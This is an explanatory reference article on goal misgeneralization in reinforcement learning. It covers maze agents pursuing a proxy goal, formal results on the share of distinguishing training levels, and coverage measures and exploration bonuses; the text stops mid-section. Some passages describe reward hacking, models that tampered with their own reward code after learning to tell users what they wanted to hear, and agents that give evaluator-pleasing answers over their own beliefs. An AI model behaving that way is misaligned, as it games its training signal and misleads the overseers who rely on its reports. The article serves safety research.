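# How exploration coverage shapes the objectives an agent learns

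## Why the same training can fit several goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a robot's surroundings or a chat with a user. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that earned more reward, without anyone telling it which actions were right.

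A trained agent can fail when its surroundings change. Often it gets stuck or acts at random, but sometimes it skilfully pursues a goal its designers didn't want, even though they rewarded the right thing throughout training. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization. Whether it happens depends partly on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent situations in which the designers' goal and a rival goal call for different behaviour.

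### States, rewards and policies

At each step the environment is in some state. In a maze game, the state comprises the walls, the player's position and the position of whatever the player is after. The agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes; in modern systems a neural network usually computes it. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a discount on later ones:

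G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that when γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so quicker routes have higher returns. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A common method is to run the current policy, compare the returns, and adjust the network to make actions that preceded high returns more probable.

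Such an agent learns from what happens to it, which depends on its policy. The visitation distribution is how often each state, or each state-action pair, occurs under a policy or in the training data. An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far (exploitation) may never discover a better one, but trying other actions (exploration) gives up reward in the meantime. A crude compromise is to act at random on a small share of steps. Designers can also add an exploration bonus, extra reward during training for novel, surprising or rarely visited experience.

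Many environments also come in versions, called levels. For example, a program might generate a new maze for each episode, and each maze is one level. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) formally models whatever distinguishes one level from another as fixed throughout an episode.

### A mouse, a maze and two goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but in their training mazes it was always in the upper right corner, while the walls still differed from maze to maze. When they put the cheese back at random spots after training, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

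The reward was correct throughout, but this did not help because, in the training mazes, rewarding the mouse for reaching the cheese was equivalent to rewarding it for reaching the corner. Suppose one reward function gives 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, and another gives 1 when it first reaches the corner. The cheese and the corner are the same square in every training maze, so a route that reaches that square at step t has a return of γᵗ under both functions, and a route that never reaches it has a return of zero under both. Since every route has the same return under both functions, every possible policy has the same expected return under both.

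A learning algorithm works from observations, actions and rewards, and these would all stay the same if one of these reward functions were swapped for the other. The updates push the mouse from the 17-step route to the 15-step route, but none of them favours "reach the cheese" over "reach the corner". Training for longer doesn't change this, because it only adds more of the same data.

Adding more mazes doesn't clarify the goal if the cheese is always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues needed to vary the walls because an agent that always sees the same maze tends to memorize a sequence of moves, which doesn't help it in a new maze. Their generator changed the walls but kept the cheese in place, so training built skill at solving mazes but left the goal ambiguous. The same ambiguity arises in CoinRun, the platform game in their best-known experiment, because the coin is at the end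 of every level.

The intended goal is the reward function that the designers want the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is another reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some other situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) classify levels as distinguishing or non-distinguishing. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such levels, they write, "never offer a training signal against optimally pursuing the proxy goal". In a distinguishing level, a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can perform poorly on the intended goal.

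The word "can" in the definition matters when there is more than one shortest route to the corner. If there are two and the cheese lies on only one of them, a corner-seeking mouse may miss the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. If the cheese lies on the only shortest route, the mouse reaches it anyway, as fast as any mouse could, and the level is not distinguishing. The definition is also deliberately one-sided, since it covers only whether training in a level would penalize a mouse for pursuing the proxy at the expense of the cheese.

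When training contains no situations that distinguish between the goals, which one the agent learns depends on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters, and on inductive bias. Inductive bias is the tendency of a model and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### Three layers of coverage

As the maze shows, an agent can explore thoroughly without its training data covering the relevant situations. Coverage has three layers: which levels the designer's generator produces, which states the agent reaches in those levels, and which actions it tries in those states.

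Each layer can have its own gap. Suppose the designer repairs the generator so that one maze in a hundred has the cheese somewhere other than the corner. The mouse may still run straight to the corner without coming near the cheese, so the training data contain a distinguishing level but not the states that matter in it. Or the mouse may reach the junction where the corridor to the cheese begins and carry straight on, so the data contain that state but not the action of turning. In both cases the mouse earns nothing in that maze. The zero return may weaken its habit of running to the corner, but the data still contain no example of the better route.

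An exploration bonus works on states and actions. Weltevrede and colleagues give a standard form, which replaces the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

R(s, a) + β / √N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state so far, and β sets how much the bonus counts. On the first count the bonus is β, and by the hundredth it has shrunk to a tenth of that. The agent earns more by going where it has seldom been. In the mazes with misplaced cheese, that could well bring the mouse to the cheese it would otherwise have missed.

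But the bonus cannot change where the cheese is, because the generator places it before the mouse takes its first step. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze, even a mouse that has stood on every square and tried every turn has collected data that fit both goals as well as before. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, make the same point with the background colour of a game. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training levels has a non-zero chance of leading to it. A state with a new background colour is unreachable because the agent cannot change the background during an episode. They add that an agent can sometimes manipulate one level until it resembles another. A mouse able to push the cheese out of its corner could, in principle, create a situation that distinguishes the two goals, so the limit depends on what the environment lets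 the agent change.

A gap in state coverage can cause goal misgeneralization by itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a grid game in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn nothing. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is sensible. In 200-step test episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training episodes had rarely lasted until the monsters were gone, so the goal of collecting shields for their own sake had led to much the same behavior as the goal of collecting them for protection. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes of the same game, encountered monster-free states during training and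 behaved as intended.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

The literature has two standard definitions, and they do not pick out quite the same cases.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent acts in a goal-directed way in a new environment but earns low reward there. To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory, the record of its states and actions. Either an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule with no goal. They average each explanation over many candidate reward functions or rules, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand. The policy meets the definition if test reward is low and the agent explanation gives the observed trajectories a higher probability, on average, than the device explanation does. The same calculation also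 ranks the reward functions the agent might be pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues tried this method in a small grid world. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent both to a policy that reliably headed for the goal's old location and to one that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorized one path and failed from any other starting point received a probability of 0.0674. At least in a toy environment, the method can distinguish a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that is incompetent. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that sensible prior weights over goals are hard to choose.

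Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but behave in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They count a model as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to perform the task well. They call this test provisional.

The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, an expert partner often showed the way. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe its own past rewards. This is goal misgeneralization because the agent could still get through the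 obstacles but used that ability to follow the partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability.

Because of the capability condition, the two definitions classify an agent differently if it moves purposefully towards the wrong thing and could not readily learn to do the right one. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues' definition also applies outside reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the model first asks for the missing values. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

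### What the word "goal" commits anyone to

Both definitions of a goal are based on behaviour. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs doesn't require an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Saying that the mouse has the goal of reaching the corner means that a single reward function summarizes what it does across many mazes.

Researchers can sometimes measure how accurately a description of an agent's preferences summarises its behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairings of 24 objects. For each agent, they fitted one score per object to part of the data and used the scores to predict the rest. The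 scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often in about 90 per cent of the held-out pairs, although nothing in the training had required such consistency. Describing these agents in terms of preferences is useful because a few numbers summarise much of their behaviour.

Describing an agent's goal from its behaviour has limits, because several goals may fit the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural methods also run into "insurmountable conceptual ambiguities" over what counts as a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the more concrete difficulty that an agent may miss its target while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs. A mouse that runs to the corner might be after the corner, or it might be after cheese that its network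 wrongly registers there, and in these mazes its behaviour looks the same either way. The 2026 paper therefore decodes a language model's internal map of a grid and checks the model's moves against that map. The behavioural description is often enough to predict where the mouse will run, but it may not be enough to work out how to correct the mouse.

### When the reward itself is wrong

The term goal misgeneralization applies when the reward is correct. Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. For example, if the maze program gives a reward of 1 each time the mouse touches the cheese but fails to end the episode, the mouse can hack the reward by repeatedly stepping on and off the cheese.

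Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. Reward hacking scores high, and goal misgeneralization scores poorly. The distinction matters for exploration because a correct reward has more chances to fix the policy when the agent meets more situations. If the reward is flawed, wider exploration also gives the agent more chances to find the flaw.

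The test needs a reward that someone can evaluate in the new situation. If a careless designer had rewarded the corner of the maze instead of the cheese, every number in training would have been the same, and so would the resulting mouse, but the diagnosis would differ. Whether a reward is "correct" therefore depends partly on the values it would assign in levels that training never contained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish between the goals, and warn that real reward functions may go wrong in these rare cases.

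When the reward comes from human judgement, it can remain unclear whether a model misbehaves because its training data fitted several goals or because the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

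A flawed reward and goal misgeneralization can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes models trained in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally, those models then tampered with their own code to change their reward. The models learned the minor gaming from the flawed reward and generalized from it to tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also says that reward tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

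## Theory: when a proxy goal is nearly optimal in training

If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, training cannot favour the cheese over the corner. Few training sets are that uniform. Suppose one maze in a hundred has its cheese somewhere else. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns slightly less than one that always finds the cheese, so the updates push the policy a little towards the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this push can be too small to matter. When levels that distinguish the two goals are rare, a policy can pursue the proxy goal in every level and still come close to the best possible training return.

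### Levels, returns and the shift to deployment

In this model, an environment consists of a set of levels, the states, the actions and the rules for how actions change states. The reward function is separate, so two goals can score the same policy in the same maze. V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and Ṽ(π, θ) is its expected return under the proxy goal. Both lie between 0 and 1. V(π, train) is the average of V over the levels the training generator produces, and V(π, deploy) is the average over the levels the agent meets after training.

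In the theorem, a level is distinguishing at separation c if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than c short of the best possible return on the intended goal. As before, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. When c is above zero, some levels can fit neither definition, because optimal pursuit of the proxy can lose some return there but never more than c. The model excludes these levels. A share α of training levels is distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share, β, is distinguishing. The worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1.

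A single bad policy is enough to make a level distinguishing. What the mouse does after first reaching the corner doesn't affect its return under the proxy goal. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the start by the direct route and 40 steps by way of the corner. With a discount factor of 0.999, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues use in their experiments, a mouse that takes the direct route earns a return of 0.98. One that goes to the corner and then to the cheese earns 0.96, and one that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing. Both corner policies are optimal for the proxy, and staying there makes the level distinguishing for any c below 0.98.

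### Theorem 1

Training has a finite budget and rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy whose average training return is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem covers ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels. The second, which is more encouraging, covers training that selects the levels where the agent does worst.

Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with three properties:

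V(π, train) ≥ max V(train) − ε

Ṽ(π, deploy) = max Ṽ(deploy)

V(π, deploy) < max V(deploy) − βc

Here "max" is the best average return any policy can achieve on those levels. In words, the policy is good enough to pass training, but in deployment it pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than β times c.

The proof builds such a policy one level at a time. In each distinguishing level, the policy acts in a way that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than c on the intended goal. The definition guarantees that such behavior exists. In every other level, the policy can act in any way that is optimal for the proxy. In the model, a policy can observe which level it is in, so these pieces combine into a single policy that is optimal for the proxy everywhere.

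In training, the constructed policy earns as much as an ideal policy in the non-distinguishing levels, because any policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. In the distinguishing levels, the constructed policy earns at least 0 and the ideal policy at most 1, so the shortfall is at most 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so the average shortfall is at most α, which is at most ε. In deployment, the constructed policy again loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than c in each distinguishing level. The distinguishing levels now make up a share β, so the average loss exceeds βc.

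### The sums for a corner-seeking mouse

The calculation is simplest if the mouse loses the same amount in every distinguishing level. Let c now stand for that exact loss. The mouse falls short of the optimum by αc in training and by βc in deployment.

If c = 1, the corner-seeker earns nothing in any maze with misplaced cheese, while an ideal mouse earns the full return. When α = 0.01, the corner-seeker's training shortfall is 0.01, which is within a tolerance of ε = 0.02, so it passes. If every maze in deployment has misplaced cheese, its shortfall there is 1, a hundred times as large. When α = 0.10, its training shortfall is 0.10, five times the tolerance, so it fails.

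The break-even share is ε/c, which is 0.02 in this example but would be 0.04 if the corner-seeker lost only half the return in each distinguishing maze. The theorem's condition, α ≤ ε, is the cautious version that works for any size of loss.

Raising α to 0.10 excludes a mouse that always ignores the cheese, but not every mouse that sometimes ignores it. A policy within ε of optimal can lose, on average, at most ε/α in the distinguishing levels of training, which here is 0.02/0.10, or a fifth of the return. A mouse that finds the cheese in four out of five of those mazes and runs to the corner in the fifth would still be within ε of optimal, but it would do badly if deployment consisted mostly of the kind of maze it gets wrong. At α = 0.01 the bound is 2, which is more than any policy can lose, so the tolerance doesn't limit behaviour in the distinguishing levels.

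The tolerance also has to cover mistakes of every kind. An average return of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, could come from a mouse that gets lost at random in one maze in fifty, or from a mouse that fails in every maze of one rare type. A designer who looks only at the average return can't tell the two apart.

The value of ε depends on the network, the algorithm and the length of training, and more training should lower it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in a second set of mazes, where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. With a distinguishing share of one in a thousand, ordinary training still produced agents that sought the dish after 200 million steps, but the problem gradually went away as training continued. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not solve the problem. Longer training can therefore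 help when α is small, but not when it is zero. In runs of normal length, the share that was enough to prevent the problem ranged from about 1 to about 10 per cent, depending on the environment.

### Which near-optimal policy training picks

Theorem 1 shows that training could accept a bad policy, not that training will find one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they describe a possibility "rather than modeling inductive bias". Training could also accept many other policies, including the ideal cheese-seeker and a mouse that solves the corner mazes but stands still whenever it sees the cheese anywhere else. That mouse has the same training shortfall as the corner-seeker, and the theorem doesn't show that training is more likely to produce skilled pursuit of the corner than standing still.

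The proof treats behaviour in each maze as a separate choice, so it can ignore how learning in one maze affects behaviour in another. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every maze. If it has learned from ninety-nine mazes with the cheese in the corner, there is good reason to expect it to run to the corner in the hundredth rather than stand still. But sharing parameters can also help, because what the network learns from a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may carry over to many others.

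One attempt to fill the gap comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They analyse an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network's parameters and updates it after each episode. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return a policy gets. After n episodes, the learner favours regions of parameter space with a low value of

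nG + λ log n

where G is the regret of the policy in that region and λ measures its complexity. Roughly, a policy is simple, with a low λ, if a large volume of nearby parameter settings does almost as well. The first term grows faster than the second. Early on, a simple policy with higher regret can beat a complex policy with lower regret, but with enough data the order reverses. The switch comes at the number of episodes n* that satisfies

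n*/log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

The corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker differ in regret by αc, as in the worked example. Suppose that corner-seeking is the simpler policy, that the difference in λ is 10 (an invented figure) and that c = 1. The switch to cheese-seeking then comes after about 650 episodes if α = 0.10, about 9,100 if α = 0.01 and about 117,000 if α = 0.001. Each tenfold cut in α, the share of distinguishing levels, multiplies the number of episodes before the switch by somewhat more than ten. If α is zero, the two policies have equal regret and the simpler one stays ahead permanently.

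These figures illustrate the formula and don't predict how a real network will behave. The formula applies only if both policies are local minima of regret, meaning that no small change to their parameters improves them. A policy that isn't the best overall must also meet a technical condition that has to be checked case by case. Elliott and colleagues add that the exact relation between their idealized learner and ordinary gradient-based training is still an open problem. The proxy is also the simpler goal in some tasks but not in others.

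Their experiment supports the predicted order. The grid was 11 by 11 squares with no inner walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random square in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it settled on definite moves towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could. It headed straight for the cheese, the intended goal, only in the third stage. At each change the regret dropped sharply and the estimate of λ rose. The agent went through a corner-seeking stage even though the cheese was placed at random in about two thirds of episodes. By the formula, this stage should last longer when that share is smaller.

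### A lemma about ambiguous training

In related work on honesty, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers could train an AI system to report what it believes, including about facts the developers cannot observe. In one example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The model might learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would answer. These predictions differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

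Their general lemma uses two definitions. Training is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. A second goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, under some new distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly by the intended one. By the lemma, training may output an agent that misgeneralizes if it is ambiguous between the intended goal and a goal that diverges substantially from it, and if it may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions.

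The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for the second goal under every distribution. On the training distributions, its behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal, so training may produce this agent. Under the new distribution, it is still competent but performs very badly on the intended goal.

The lemma and Theorem 1 apply to different cases. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, training is ambiguous, as the lemma requires. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a hundred, the lemma no longer applies, however small the difference in return, but Theorem 1 still does as long as ε is at least 0.01. The lemma also requires a sharper conflict between the goals, because every policy that is optimal for the proxy must do badly somewhere. The corner may not meet this requirement, since a mouse that touches it and then walks on to the cheese does well by both goals.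 The dish does meet it, because collecting the dish ends the episode. Theorem 1 also quantifies the loss in deployment as βc, while the lemma's "very badly" is not quantified.

Unlike Theorem 1, the lemma reaches a conclusion about what training may produce, but it assumes that training is indifferent among all agents that are optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues define training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The assumption is therefore about what developers know. As a description of learning algorithms, it would be false if Elliott and colleagues are right that learning favours simple policies. The lemma applies to developers who can't predict inductive bias, and so can't rule out the bad agent or say how probable it is.

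Going further requires an assumption about how the learned goal relates to the training reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) reach the same view in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, which considers an observer trying to predict an agent by watching it. If the agent's real goal could bear any relation to the observed one, the observer can infer nothing from its past behaviour about what it will do under new conditions. But an observer who can assume that the two goals are statistically related to some known degree can in principle bound the agent's behaviour.

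### Whether the reward is right in rare situations

Both results assume that the training reward reflects the intended goal. If it does not, the warning in Theorem 1 still largely holds, and a reward that fails in the rare levels is more cause for concern. The assumption matters for the natural remedy, raising α, because more distinguishing levels help only if the reward in them favours the intended goal.

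Reward errors can make a proxy goal nearly optimal even when some training mazes distinguish it from the intended goal. Suppose that in a share p of the mazes where cheese and dish are apart, a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese. Ignore discounting, and suppose the mouse can't see which mazes have the bug. A cheese-seeker then earns α(1 − p) from the distinguishing mazes and a dish-seeker earns αp, so the cheese-seeker's advantage is α(1 − 2p). With α = 0.10 and no bug, the advantage is 0.10. If the bug affects 45 per cent of those mazes, the advantage falls to 0.01, and the dish-seeker is again within a tolerance of 0.02. Above 50 per cent, the dish-seeker earns more than the cheese-seeker, so training favours it.

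The problem is worse if the mouse can see what triggers the bug. For example, if the bug occurs whenever the dish is in the top row, the highest-scoring policy takes the dish in exactly those mazes and the cheese in all others, and better training only makes the agent follow this policy more exactly. Friedl and colleagues prove the corresponding result for feedback from an evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent gives the answers the evaluator will accept, even when the agent believes something else. Even if training contains no mistakes, the lemma applies as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside training, and training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator.

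*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in general, an agent can't work out from the rewards alone which ones are faulty. In the paper's model, the reward an agent observes in a state can differ from the true reward, and the error can depend on the state. For any such world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both, and a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. If every combination of true reward and error is possible, no policy can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower gives it the maximum reward. The robot may suspect a short circuit, but from its rewards alone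 it can't rule out that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

Everitt and colleagues try to avoid this problem by assuming that the designers have ensured the reward is correct in some set of safe states, and that only a limited number of the other states have corrupt rewards. They considered assuming instead that observed rewards are always close to true ones, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. For instance, the robot in the shower receives the maximum reward for something worth little or nothing.

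In a simulated maze, the safe set is easy to obtain because the reward is a line of code that checks whether the mouse and the cheese are on the same square, and it works wherever the cheese is. Human judgement and learned reward models aren't guaranteed to be correct in every situation, and designers have had the least opportunity to check them in rare ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that designers know the proxy goal or can list the distinguishing levels beforehand. This makes their method more widely useful, but it also means that nobody can verify the reward in each of those levels. They suggest that later methods might treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and train for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

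## Theory: what coverage measures and exploration bonuses count

In Theorem 1, the risk depends on α, the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Designers who don't know the proxy can't count those levels. Reinforcement learning theory has measures of coverage that don't require a list of rival goals, because they compare how often something occurs in the data with how often it would occur under some policy. Designers use exploration bonuses to improve coverage during training, but bonuses differ in what they reward, and some reward things that have little to do with telling goals apart.

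### Concentrability and coverability

Coverage matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and can't gather more. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain that pair. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it in essence as

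C(μ) = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the probability that a policy reaches state s and takes action a there, and μ(s, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. The maximum runs over every state, every action and every policy under consideration. (They compute the ratio separately for each step of an episode and keep the largest.)

Suppose a mouse at a junction turns right in 90 per cent of the data and left in 10 per cent. The ratio is 1/0.10, or 10, for a policy that always turns left and about 1.1 for one that always turns right. The coefficient is the largest ratio, 10, and it would be infinite if the data contained no left turns.

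A low coefficient guarantees that some standard offline algorithms can learn a near-optimal policy from a manageable amount of data. One is fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly re-estimates the value of each action from the reward that followed it and the current estimate for the next state. The number of samples it needs grows with the coefficient and episode length, but doesn't depend directly on the number of states. The guarantee also requires "Bellman completeness", which means the network must be able to represent the result of updating any value estimate it can represent. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that adding even one function to the set of functions a network can represent can break this condition, so a larger network doesn't automatically satisfy it.

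Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, describe a weaker condition called single-policy concentrability, which compares the data with the optimal policy alone. It can be enough for offline methods that avoid actions the data cover poorly.

Coverability is the lowest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve in a given environment. At the junction, the best data would contain equal numbers of left and right turns, which gives a ratio of 2 for either policy. Xie and colleagues prove that coverability also equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy can reach each pair. At the junction, this sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Coverability is lower when different policies mostly visit the same places than when they can spread out widely.

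Low coverability helps an agent that gathers its own data, even if it doesn't know which data distribution would be best. Xie and colleagues prove this for an algorithm called GOLF, which acts on the most optimistic value estimate that still fits its data. Under Bellman completeness, its average shortfall after T episodes is at most about

H √(C/T)

where H is the length of an episode and C is the coverability, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the function class. Four times as many episodes therefore halve the bound. An environment where merely the optimal policy is easy to cover doesn't offer the same guarantee. Li adds that low coverability doesn't help every kind of learner: for methods that search a set of policies without assuming anything about value functions, there are environments with constant coverability in which the data requirement still grows exponentially with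 the length of an episode.

These guarantees are about return in one environment with one fixed mix of levels, which limits what they imply about goals. Suppose every maze has the junction and one in a hundred has its cheese on the left instead of in the corner on the right. No policy can turn left in a maze with misplaced cheese in more than 1 per cent of episodes, because the generator sets how often such mazes occur. If the data split evenly between left and right turns in every maze, this event occurs in 0.5 per cent of their episodes. The ratio of the two frequencies is 2, just as in the common mazes. If the generator never misplaces the cheese (α is zero), those states drop out of the calculation, and the coefficient can still be as good as possible.

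### From coverage of levels to goals

To connect coverage with goals, the ratio has to compare deployment with training. The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Let κ be the largest ratio, over all levels, between a level's probability in deployment and its probability in training. No level is then more than κ times as likely in deployment as in training. Summing over the distinguishing levels gives

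β ≤ κα, and so α ≥ β/κ

A policy that pursues the proxy and loses at least c in every distinguishing level falls at least αc short of the best training return, which is at least βc/κ. Training that accepts only policies within ε of optimal excludes this policy if βc/κ is greater than ε, or equivalently if

κ < βc/ε

With β = 1, c = 1 and ε = 0.02, κ has to be below 50. If the training and deployment generators differ only in how often they misplace the cheese, the earlier example's training shares of α = 0.01 and α = 0.10 give κ = 100 and κ = 10, so only the second meets the condition. If the mouse lost only half its return in each distinguishing maze, the limit would fall to 25.

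The same ratio also limits the shortfall of every other policy, including those that pursue a proxy nobody has thought of. If policies can observe which level they are in, as the model behind Theorem 1 assumes, the best policy is optimal in every level, so no policy has a negative shortfall in any level. A policy's average shortfall in deployment is therefore at most κ times its average shortfall in training, or κε. With ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.10 when κ = 5 but 1 when κ = 50, which excludes nothing. A designer who also wants to exclude mice that only sometimes ignore misplaced cheese needs a ratio well below 50.

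Calculating κ requires knowing how likely each level is in deployment, but not which levels distinguish the goals. A single level that occurs in deployment and never in training makes κ infinite, even if training contained plenty of other distinguishing levels. A low κ is therefore sufficient but not necessary to exclude the proxy. κ describes the generators, whereas an agent trains on a finite sample of their mazes, so its network still has to generalize to mazes it hasn't seen.

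Coverage of states and actions matters here because it helps to make ε small. If the mouse never tries the left-hand corridor, training may not get within 0.02 of the optimum. The two kinds of coverage also multiply. If every deployment maze has misplaced cheese on the left, a policy that always turns left will turn left in such a maze in every episode, whereas this happened in only 0.5 per cent of the training data above. The ratio is 200, the product of a factor of 100 from the mix of levels and a factor of 2 from what the mouse did in them. More exploration can reduce only the factor of 2.

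Averaging is a more forgiving alternative to taking the worst ratio. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose a measure called L1-Coverage, which scores the data-gathering policies against any other policy by the average of

d(s, a) / (m(s, a) + τ d(s, a))

Here m(s, a) is how often the data-gathering policies visit the pair, d(s, a) is how often the other policy does, and τ is a small constant that stops any ratio from exceeding 1/τ. The average is over the pairs that the other policy visits. The score is the worst such average, so lower is better. Amortila and colleagues prove that data with a low score support near-optimal learning for any reward function chosen afterwards, given suitable function approximation. This is useful when the goal is in doubt, because one dataset would work whether the goal is the cheese or the corner.

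But an average can hide the rare cases that separate the two. Suppose the data split evenly between left and right turns in ordinary mazes but contain no left turns in the 1% of mazes where the cheese is misplaced. With τ = 0.01, the missing left turns raise the score against a policy that always turns left from about 2 to about 3, but they make the worst ratio infinite.

### What each bonus pays for

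Bonuses steer an agent during training without anyone calculating these coefficients. Amortila and colleagues remark that count-based bonuses implicitly encourage coverage but don't appear to optimize an explicit coverage objective.

A count bonus shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. In a large environment, exact states rarely recur, so designers use a pseudo-count instead. The pseudo-count estimates how many times an observation has effectively occurred before, based on how much the probability a model assigns to it rises after one more occurrence.

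Random network distillation, or RND, measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random parameters and computes some arbitrary function f(s) of the state. Training adjusts the other to give the same output on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

(f̂(s) − f(s))²

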